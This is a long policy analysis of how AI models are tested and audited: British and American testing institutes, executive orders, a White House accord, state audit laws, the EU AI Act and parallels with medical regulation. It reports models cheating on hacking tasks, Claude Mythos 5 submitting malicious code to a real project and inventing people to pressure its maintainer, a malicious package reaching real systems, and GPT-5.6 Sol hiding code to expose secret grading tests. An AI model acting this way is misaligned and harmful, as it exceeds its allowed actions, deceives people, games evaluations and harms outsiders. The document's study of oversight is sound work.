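METR could publish its disagreement with Anthropic, but it could not make the company act on it. The government institutes that test AI in Britain and the United States, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also cannot order a company to hand over a model or stop it from releasing one.

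### How the institutes get their models

AISI dates from November 2023 and is now part of Britain's science department. Taxpayers fund it, and in October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Developers give it their models voluntarily and often let it switch off the filters that block dangerous requests in the public versions. AISI publishes many of its results, including unflattering ones. In July 2026 it reported that it had tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks and that all five had cheated, according to Constantin's (2026) *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

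CAISI, called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, is part of NIST, a standards agency in the Commerce Department. It is also publicly funded and depends on voluntary agreements, the first of which it signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. It has published evaluations of Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, which anyone can download and test without the developer's permission.

The two institutes design and run tests themselves, while the FDA mostly reviews tests that drug companies run. The FDA can keep a drug off the market, but the institutes have no such power over AI models.

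Government institutes can also lose access to models. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released that model in September without giving it to AISI first, the first time it had done so. METR did test the model before its release. Anthropic said that only certain American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access. British testers may therefore depend on the US government as well as the developer for access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models in future.

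### A simulated network that two models broke into

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network without human help. AISI had consulted the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber agency, when it built its recent test networks. The network in this test had stronger security than an earlier version and no deliberately planted way in. Both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

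GPT-6.2 Astra hacked a network in all 12 attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). If the attempts were independent, its true success rate on this network is at least 78%, with 95% confidence. Its success rate against a real company could be much lower, because AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

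The result is still a useful outside check on OpenAI's own assessment. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had a "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model can reach that level by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. The private testing firm Irregular found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could endanger real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Both results can be true because the targets were different, but a reader who had seen only Irregular's would have had less reason to worry.

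AISI's place in government also helps a warning reach the people who need it. After the report, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess how well they could withstand attacks (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). However, OpenAI had already released both models, so the published result could help defenders prepare but could not affect the release decision.

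### The test that reached real people

Four months earlier, another AISI test had gone badly wrong. Between 25 and 28 July, the institute set seven models the task of finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. It gave them internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, some of the models then acted against real people and organisations outside the test:

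| Model | Runs | Runs with actions outside the test | Number of such actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project. It then invented several people and used them to pressure a maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

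AISI admitted several mistakes. In some runs, faulty instructions led the model to treat the task as impossible unless it went beyond its limits. AISI had not told the model to leave outsiders alone. It had judged internet access an acceptable risk with weaker models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. It also had no system for watching the test as it ran. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour, but the behaviour had started as early as 25 July.

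The faulty instructions do not fully explain what happened, because the model sometimes behaved the same way with correct ones. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

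Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the same events. Anthropic and AISI each accepted some of the responsibility. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that AISI said its choices had partly enabled the behaviour, and that Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models recognised the test. Nobody could have weighed these explanations if only one organisation had seen the evidence.

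### Who tests the testers?

AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access and improved its monitoring. It also promised to check that models can solve each task in the intended way. These changes are sensible, but AISI chose them after investigating itself, and critics make the same objection to developers' risk reports. AISI said in August that it intended to have METR review the incident independently, but the two had not yet settled the review's scope. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI declined interview requests and that the government did not make its staff available.

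Private testers have had similar accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during tests built by one outside partner, which Forkast names as Irregular. AISI had connected its models to the internet on purpose, but in these four cases the connection was a mistake, and Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that reached 15 real systems.

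Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 records of past tests. In August, while gathering material for METR, it found records that the search had missed, and these contained the fourth case. Outside scrutiny was therefore useful before METR had reported anything. Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate for eight weeks, with access to a wide range of records and to employees who could share confidential information. AISI would benefit from a review on similar terms.

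### The American order on early access

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), an executive order that set up a voluntary system for testing models before release. It gave several departments 60 days to create classified tests of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government up to 30 days' access before they release such a model to other trusted partners. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days.

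The order does not mention CAISI. It names CAISI's parent, NIST, only as an agency the lead departments must consult, so security agencies make the main decisions. The order also states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing of AI models.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department nevertheless forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. It used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Jones reports that the department worried that users could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, later described the American arrangements as a licensing system in practice.

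The US government can therefore take a model off the market, but this power does not come from CAISI or the voluntary testing system. Anthropic had no published standard that its models could pass or fail, whereas a drug company can read the FDA's rules before it begins its trials.

### Secret tests and secret rules

The administration has refused to publish the framework for these tests. The Information reported in early November that it was still refusing.

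Security is a good reason to keep parts of the testing process secret. A detailed test of hacking ability can show attackers which methods work. Published test questions may also enter the training data of new models and inflate their scores. A developer that knew the exact threshold for a covered frontier model could try to keep its model's score just below that threshold, much as Gujarat's auditors kept their readings just under the pollution limit.

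Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) argued for disclosure in a letter to the president that 27 other groups also signed, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. The groups accepted that the government might have to withhold some details, but wanted it to publish the framework's standards, requirements and structure. They argued that a framework known only to the largest companies would put smaller developers at a disadvantage, and that Congress could not write good laws on AI testing without seeing how the government already did it.

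Both sides can have most of what they want. The government could keep the test questions and the weaknesses it finds secret, but publish who makes each decision, on what grounds, how long it takes and how a company can appeal. Schools similarly publish a syllabus but not next year's exam. AISI's December report shows that a government can describe a dangerous capability in general terms, with the number of attempts and the main limitations, without giving details that would help an attacker.

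### When should a public body do the testing?

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines nine existing systems of auditing, including those for aircraft, medical software, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. It divides an audit into three steps: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. Each step can be done by a different organisation.

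They first ask how critical the audit is. An audit is more critical if the danger is poorly understood, if it could harm people outside the company, if the company's claims are expensive to check, or if the auditor has to see sensitive information. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing in industries where audits were more critical, such as aviation, and less in ones such as radio equipment, where tests are standardised and failures do less damage.

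The choice of tester also depends on who has the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently. A government agency can inspect a handful of nuclear plants, but it would struggle to test every new radio. Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies, or experts they appoint, should directly run AI tests that concern critical dangers and need deep access to a model. Private firms could handle standard benchmarks and audits of a company's management and security, under public supervision.

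The argument's main weakness is that Stein and colleagues describe how countries divide the work but, as they acknowledge, do not measure whether the division succeeds. They assume that a system works well when the auditor suits the risk. They report no major differences between the American systems and their European counterparts. But the FDA decides on medical devices in the United States, while private notified bodies certify devices with the same risks in Europe, so the level of risk alone evidently does not settle who should do the testing.

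The events of 2026 support part of their case. In 2024 they could not say how dangerous advanced AI would become. Models can now break into a well-protected network, which strengthens the argument for public involvement. Building the test of that ability also took knowledge that a national cyber agency has and most private firms lack. But Irregular, a private firm, also tests models with their safeguards off, so governments need not be the only testers with such access. Government and private testers have also both lost control of a test, so public ownership alone does not make a tester competent.

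Stein and colleagues also recommend that the law guarantee public testers access to models. Without that guarantee, a company may leave a public tester out, as the case of Mythos 5.1 shows.

The argument for public testers fits the American system less well. It holds that a private auditor may be lenient in order to be hired again, whereas public scrutiny keeps a government tester honest. If the government hides its rules, the public cannot scrutinise the tester, which then loses much of its advantage over a private auditor.

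### Political pressure, pay and staffing

A government tester does not need a developer's repeat business, but the tester's ministers may want the developer's investment or be in a dispute with it. When Trump signed the June order, Anthropic was in a legal fight with his administration over a Pentagon contract. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that day that the NSA director's wide discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies such as Anthropic (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). The forced withdrawal came ten days later. It may have been unrelated to the dispute, since the Commerce Department gave a safety reason and another agency's powers were involved. But outsiders have not seen the standard that was applied, so they cannot check that reason against it.

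In Britain the pressure is more likely to favour the companies. The government announced AISI's extra money in a package that also aims to help British AI firms grow (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Under the same plan, OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in resources to a new biosecurity laboratory (EconoTimes, *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs*, 2026). AISI's vice-chair, Jade Leung, also advises the government's AI Taskforce on security (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Her advisory role should help AISI's findings reach ministers, but it also brings the institute closer to the politicians who decide how hard to press the companies. None of this shows that AISI has softened a result, and its reports on cheating and on the two Astra models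 suggest it has not.

Governments also need enough people to do the work. Stein and colleagues estimated how many staff American public bodies devote to auditing in several industries, then scaled most of the figures to an AI industry with $25 billion in annual revenue:

| Field | Staff in the public body | Scaled to the AI industry of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
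| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 |

They concluded that a country such as the United States would need hundreds of people if AI remained as critical as nuclear power or aviation. The estimate is very rough, because it ranges from under 30 to 2,000 depending on which industry AI most resembles. They also suggested that a single threat might need up to a dozen auditors, so a small institute could cover only a few threats at once.

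Even with funding, the institutes may struggle to fill these jobs, because frontier developers want the same skills and can pay an experienced researcher several times a civil servant's salary. Testers who hope to work for a developer later may also hesitate to offend it. The June order required the government to expand hiring through the US Tech Force, a scheme launched in December 2025 to recruit technical staff. The scheme had brought in ten people by late May, according to Defense One.

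## Rules that call for outside auditors: the White House accord, US state laws and the EU AI Act

The British and American institutes test some models, but they are too small to test every developer's models for every danger. In 2026 American politicians also tried to get developers to hire outside auditors. Their efforts range from a short voluntary accord to an Illinois law that lets the state fine a developer for skipping its yearly audit.

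### The accord of 29 September

President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and he told federal agencies to adopt it the same day.) As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

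- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. They cover hacking and biological and chemical dangers.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

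A board committee could help when managers ignore their own staff. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The accord contained no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

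| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for its technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Set its own minimum standards for these safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene the independent board committee |

The order of these deadlines is odd because a company can hire its auditor a month before the auditor has any minimum standards to check against. The company also writes those standards itself.

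### What the accord leaves open

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't specify who may act as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, for example if one hired specialists with no other ties to the company and the other hired the consultants who designed its controls. The accord does leave this gap, though Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would benefit from a rule requiring accredited assessors.

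The companies have also set no date for finishing the audits, so each can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Anthropic may have little left to do, since METR and others already work with it as embedded evaluators.

Nobody outside the company can force it to act on a bad result. That is the job of the board committee, whose members have a duty to the company. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor as calling the accord nonbinding. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters the accord was only "a start". The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

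### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, compares the frontier AI laws of Illinois, California and New York. Of the three, only Illinois requires independent audits. From 1 January 2028, each large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to check whether it complies with the law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

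The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have worked with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must provide everything the auditor reasonably needs, including the full versions of documents it published with redactions. To protect secrets, the developer can require the auditor to read these full versions on site and can restrict note-taking.

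These rules settle several questions that the accord leaves open. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor and can hire a different one the next year, as Gujarat's factories could before the experiment there. The ban on financial interests also doesn't clearly stop an auditor from selling the developer advice, which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricts for auditors of company accounts.

The law's main weakness is that auditors judge developers by rules the developers write themselves. Each developer must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with it. The law lists the topics the framework must cover but sets no limit on acceptable risk. Suppose one developer promises to stop a release if a model gives any useful help with biological weapons, and another promises only to discuss such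 a result internally. The second developer will pass more easily, even if its model is more dangerous.

A developer therefore has a reason to promise little. The law partly counters this by making the framework public, so outsiders can criticise a weak one, and by requiring a published justification within 30 days of any material change. But nobody in Illinois can reject a weak framework the way the FDA can reject a poorly designed drug trial.

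The audit could still have given METR's disagreement with Anthropic more force. If Anthropic's published framework had included its threshold for faster AI research, an auditor would have had to consider whether the company had applied that threshold properly. The auditor could have reported a serious departure from the framework, and the state's attorney general could have sued.

The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Missing an audit and breaking the framework both count as violations. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered and trivial for the largest. A public finding that a developer had broken its safety promises might cost it more in lost customers.

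The developer must publish the auditor's report, with a summary, within 30 days of receiving it. It can remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security or public safety, but must normally describe and justify what it removed. Officials can ask to see the report, but the law lets the developer make the same redactions in their copy. FDA reviewers, by contrast, get the raw data from a drug trial.

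If a federal law, regulation or guidance document required equivalent audits and incident reports, Illinois could let developers follow it instead of the state law. The White House accord probably would not qualify, because it does not require anything.

### California and Connecticut approve assessors but require no audits

California has started by setting up a way to approve assessors. Under SB 813, which the governor signed in September 2026, a state agency will designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), outside bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria. The agency must consider whether applicants have the right staff, manage conflicts of interest and operate independently of the companies they assess. IVOs may charge those companies market rates,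 but not fees that depend on the result of the assessment.

The agency must also set out how it will suspend or remove an IVO for reasons such as false statements or poor cybersecurity. Every IVO must report each year on its methods and on any funding changes that affect its independence. European states supervise notified bodies similarly. However, makers of riskier medical devices must use a notified body, while AI companies in California do not have to use an IVO.

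According to Kalkar and colleagues, a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors and requires them to register by 2029. California's list of IVOs might also help developers choose a competent auditor for Illinois, although the Illinois law doesn't refer to it.

Connecticut is trying the idea on a smaller scale. Under HB 5222, passed in May 2026, the state can approve up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against its own standards. Companies can volunteer, and a verified company gains what Kalkar and colleagues call "evidentiary support" in civil cases. Virginia has commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful, and an Ohio bill would let the attorney general license them and revoke the licences of any whose methods became obsolete.

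| | Who must have an audit | Who may do it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nobody by law; six companies have promised one | Not defined | The company's board oversees repairs |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | A competent third party chosen by the developer | A redacted public report, and possible fines for violations |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | IVOs designated by the state | A court may consider the audit |
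| Connecticut HB 5222 | Nobody | Up to five IVOs approved by the state | A verified company gains evidence for civil cases |

Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, defends this approach in ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. He argues that IVOs can keep up with the technology, whereas a law that prescribed one test would soon be out of date. This is a good reason to keep detailed tests out of statutes, but a weaker one for making assessment voluntary, because a legislature could require an assessment and leave the methods to experts.

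### Two proposals in Congress

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, proposed that independent verification organisations (IVOs) audit frontier models for catastrophic risk twice a year. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would license most of these IVOs. The draft would also override some state laws on AI. In July, members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER AI Act, which would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by IVOs licensed through the Commerce Department. Neither proposal had become law when Kalkar and colleagues reviewed them in October.

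A six-month review cycle is twice as fast as Illinois's, but leading laboratories release a new model about every two months. An assessor might examine one model in detail while two others were released without review, unless a new release also triggered a review.

Federal licensing would also need an impartial licensor. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that a White House office had asked officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently CAISI's new name, to report to it informally. An administration that controlled the licensor could favour assessors it liked or threaten those it didn't. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make that harder.

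Anthropic has proposed a draft bill under which, according to Kalkar and colleagues, the government could act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of a catastrophe that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. Developers would then know when to expect intervention. But METR's work at Anthropic showed that experts with excellent access may find that a company has plausibly crossed a threshold without being able to prove it. Under such a law, the government could not act then.

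### How the EU divides the checking

The EU AI Act covers many ordinary uses of AI as well as frontier models, but it lets makers check most high-risk systems themselves. The procedure depends on the kind of AI:

| Kind of AI | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Most listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk biometric systems, such as some facial recognition | The provider or a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
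| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under existing law | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | The developer, under the AI Office's supervision | 2 August 2025 |

The EU AI Act's procedure for a hiring tool is called internal control. The provider checks its own quality system and technical documents against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. No outsider has to approve the documents before the tool goes on sale, although authorities can ask for them later.

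The provider of a biometric system can also use internal control if it has fully applied the EU's official technical standards. If it hasn't, or if those standards don't exist yet, a notified body must assess the system. AI in a medical device goes through the usual procedure for that device. The triage assistant on the hospital's website would therefore probably need a notified body, but a tool that ranks job applicants would not.

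New York City requires an independent auditor to test hiring tools, but the test is narrow and easy to avoid. The EU's requirements for these tools are much broader and include data quality, accuracy and human oversight, but the provider judges whether it has met them.

EU lawmakers explained in the Act's preamble that they limited certifiers' role at first because existing certifiers knew product safety, and the risks of AI were different. This caution is understandable after the shortages that followed the medical device reform. A 2026 amendment, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, then delayed the high-risk rules from their original dates in 2026 and 2027, so Europeans will wait longer even for the self-assessments.

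The EU AI Act requires developers to evaluate any general-purpose model with systemic risk, meaning one powerful enough to cause large-scale harm. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act does not require a third party to take part. The AI Office can investigate and fine developers.

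A voluntary code of practice goes into more detail. It also calls for signatories to have outside evaluators test these models. There are exceptions, including one for developers that have looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Developers can use the code to help show that they comply with the Act. But it binds only its signatories, and Schwab and colleagues found that the EU still had no official technical standard for general-purpose models.

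### Self-assessment in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues studied how governments that host no frontier developer try to regulate models built elsewhere. They examined the EU and 19 countries, including Britain, Japan, Kenya and Brazil, and recorded provisions in laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills up to 30 July 2026. They found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI in 16 of the 20 jurisdictions.

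Of the 136 provisions, 90 (66%) provided for self-assessment and 30 (22%) allowed assessment by an independent third party. Some provisions offer a choice, so the two groups overlap, and at least 16 provisions fall into neither. Many of the 136 assign evaluation to a public authority or create a testing institute that no one is required to use.

These figures cover what governments have written, not how often companies test their systems. A sentence in a strategy counts as much as a legal duty, and a government that writes many detailed guidelines adds more to the total. The Australian state of New South Wales alone accounts for 13 provisions. But the figures do show that governments have rarely made outside testing compulsory. Only six of the 136 provisions are binding law, and only two of those, one in the EU and one in South Korea, require the company that built a general-purpose model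 to evaluate it.

Governments have often borrowed the existing independent checks on AI from other fields. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, for example, tells financial firms to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. Such rules are easier to introduce because the regulator already supervises the firms, but they rarely apply to the company that trained the model.

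Most provisions also don't specify what a system must do to pass. A government may require a "safety test" without naming the test, the acceptable number of failures or the consequence of exceeding it. Without an agreed limit on failures, an independent assessor has to either invent one or report the results and leave the judgement to someone else.

Voluntary rules can have more force than their wording suggests. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The six American signatories may similarly take the White House accord seriously because the same administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. But fear of the government can only make a company hire an auditor, not determine what the auditor should check.

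### Should a pass help a company in court?

Companies have more reason to pay for an assessment if it protects them in court. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* summarises an earlier version of SB 813, under which certification might have shielded developers from liability through a legal presumption. The final law gives developers much less protection. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit was done to the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

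In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, warns that badly designed assessment can protect AI companies more than it protects people. Its example is New York City's hiring law, which seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. An employer could post a favourable audit based on pooled data and then cite it when a rejected applicant complained.

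Supporters reply that honest companies also need a way to show that they took care. Otherwise, a company that pays for a demanding assessment may be no better off in court than one that never tested its product. This is a fair point, but California's wording deals with it better than a presumption would, because the company can present the audit and the injured person can show that the assessor was lenient, tested an older version or found a fault that the company ignored.

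The Great American AI Act would protect the IVOs themselves from lawsuits unless they committed wilful misconduct. TÜV Rheinland was liable in France for a lack of prudence and vigilance, not for joining in PIP's fraud. Under the American draft, an equally careless assessor would apparently owe its victims nothing. Some protection may be necessary, because a small assessor could not survive a lawsuit over a billion-dollar disaster and might refuse the work. A cap on damages or compulsory insurance would limit that risk without excusing carelessness altogether.

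### Catastrophes and everyday harms

Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion in property, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without human oversight, or escaping control. Both federal proposals also focus on catastrophic risks.

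Many serious harms fall outside this definition. The first Epic sepsis model missed 1,709 cases at one hospital in less than a year, but no single incident involved 50 patients. A hiring tool could reject thousands of people unfairly without injuring anyone physically. Kalkar and colleagues fear that money and expertise will go to questions that interest frontier developers, while hospitals and employers get little help with the products they use. They want IVOs to examine systems where people use them, and developers to share the information needed to do so.

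Defenders of the narrow focus can point out that a catastrophe may be irreversible, while courts and existing regulators already deal with discrimination and faulty medical products. There are also few enough frontier developers for a government to supervise them all. Kalkar and colleagues accept that not every AI tool needs an independent assessment, and that a developer's own tests or compliance with existing rules can sometimes be enough.

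The two aims require different assessors. Someone who can judge whether a model would help to build a biological weapon may know nothing about hospital waiting rooms. If the first laws require only assessments of catastrophic risk, hospitals will still depend on their own limited tests and on vendors' figures. This is a reason to pass further laws on high-risk products, as Europe has, but not a reason to delay the audits in Illinois.

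### Who is qualified, and who is too close?

Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand models and attacks, from assurance professionals, who know how to check evidence and internal controls. An accountant might confirm that a laboratory ran every promised test without noticing that the tests were too easy, while a machine learning researcher might notice this but fail to ask whether managers had deleted the bad results. Illinois in effect requires both kinds of skill, so an auditing firm may have to hire or work with AI specialists.

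Private companies have started to combine the two. AICPA, the American accountants' body, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company now offer an examination of a company's controls together with certification of its AI agents under the AIUC-1 standard, which includes new tests every quarter. This may suit business software, but it is much less clear that it would reveal whether a frontier model had concealed its abilities.

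Experts disagree about how to test AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that assessors still find it very difficult to design evaluations that reliably measure what they intend. A licence can show that an assessor is experienced, honest and well organised, but it can't make the assessor's tests reliable, so California is right to plan regular revisions of its criteria.

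Many of the best evaluators also know the people they evaluate. Kalkar and colleagues quote researchers at the Center who describe "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' staff. These researchers worry about a "monoculture" in which both groups hold similar views on which risks matter. A ban on financial ties would not prevent this, because an evaluator who takes no money from a developer may still have trained with its researchers and overlook the same risks.

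The defence of using evaluators with industry ties is that people with the necessary skills have often worked in or near the industry, as the FDA found when it defined independence for data monitoring committees. METR criticised Anthropic's February report, which shows that familiarity doesn't always lead to leniency. But shared assumptions are harder to detect than leniency, because the evaluator and developer may sincerely agree. Kalkar and colleagues recommend teams with a wider mix of skills, and safeguards against bias like those in forensic science. Mixed teams should help most with choosing which dangers to test for, since a specialist may still have to run the tests.

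### Too few assessors, and the cost to small firms

Six of the world's largest AI companies have promised to hire auditors by the end of December, but few people are qualified to do the work. Companies that already have a good relationship with an evaluator will probably use that evaluator, and the others may hire general consulting firms. If every company with an AI product also needed an audit, many assessors would have to learn on the job or rush the work.

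Supporters of compulsory audits can argue that specialists will not train as auditors unless companies are required to pay for audits. Illinois's start date gives firms more than a year to prepare, and the law applies to only a few companies. Starting with a small group of companies seems wiser than risking a shortage of auditors like the one at Europe's notified bodies.

Disputes over access could make the shortage worse by wasting assessors' time. Illinois promises auditors what they reasonably need but has no quick way to settle disagreements about what that includes. Kalkar and colleagues propose an impartial arbitration authority. A company that objected to a request would have to suggest another way of providing the evidence, and the authority would make a binding decision.

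Small companies worry more about the price. Desai argues that smaller developers should not face assessments so expensive that they can't take part. Whenever a start-up changed its product substantially, it might have to pay for something like PwC's 520 hours of work on one bank's email tool.

Illinois avoids most of this problem by exempting developers with revenue of $500 million or less from the audit. A developer below that limit could still build a dangerous model, but few genuinely small firms can afford to train one with more than 10^26 operations. The audit rule doesn't cover small integrators, though they may still have to pay for a certificate if large customers demand one.

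## Which parts of medical testing carry over to AI

Illinois will make large AI developers hire auditors, but the developers will write the rules the auditors apply. Medical regulators set more of the rules themselves and enforce them through safeguards that took decades to build. Most of these safeguards suit a narrow AI product, such as a program that warns of sepsis, better than a general-purpose model.

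### A stated intended use

Stating what a product is for is as useful a safeguard for a narrow AI product as for a drug. When a company says its program warns of sepsis in adult hospital patients, a tester knows which patients to study, what counts as an error and roughly how much harm an error does. A regulator can also object if the company starts selling the program for newborn babies.

A general-purpose model can draft letters, write software and answer medical questions, and customers invent new uses after its release. Its developer usually publishes a list of forbidden uses rather than intended ones. A hospital can learn almost nothing about a model's medical advice from a good result on software. This supports the rule Kalkar and colleagues propose, that a finding should cover only what the assessor examined.

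A general-purpose AI model has no single intended use to test. Drugs have a milder version of this problem, because doctors may prescribe an approved drug for another disease. But its side effects will often be similar, so much of the safety evidence remains useful. Testers of a general-purpose model can instead check for a list of dangers, such as help with biological weapons, regardless of what the model is for. Frontier developers and government institutes already do this. This leaves the firms that build products on the model to test ordinary uses, such as triage.

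### Protocols, endpoints and comparison groups

The practice of fixing a protocol in advance carries over almost unchanged. Before testing, an AI firm can file its questions, its instructions to the model, the number of runs and the scoring rules with someone who will later see the results. AI firms arguably need this more than drug companies, because a late-stage drug trial takes years, while an AI test can be repeated in an afternoon with slightly different instructions until the score improves.

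However, a general-purpose model can do things that nobody foresaw when writing the test protocol. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. The model sometimes hid code in its draft answers to reveal the secret tests used to grade them. Its final score depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts. A rule written beforehand stops testers from choosing whichever count looks best, but nobody can write a rule for every trick, so testers also need freedom to look for surprises. Drug companies explore in early trials and confirm in later ones, and AI testers could similarly label their tests as exploratory or confirmatory.

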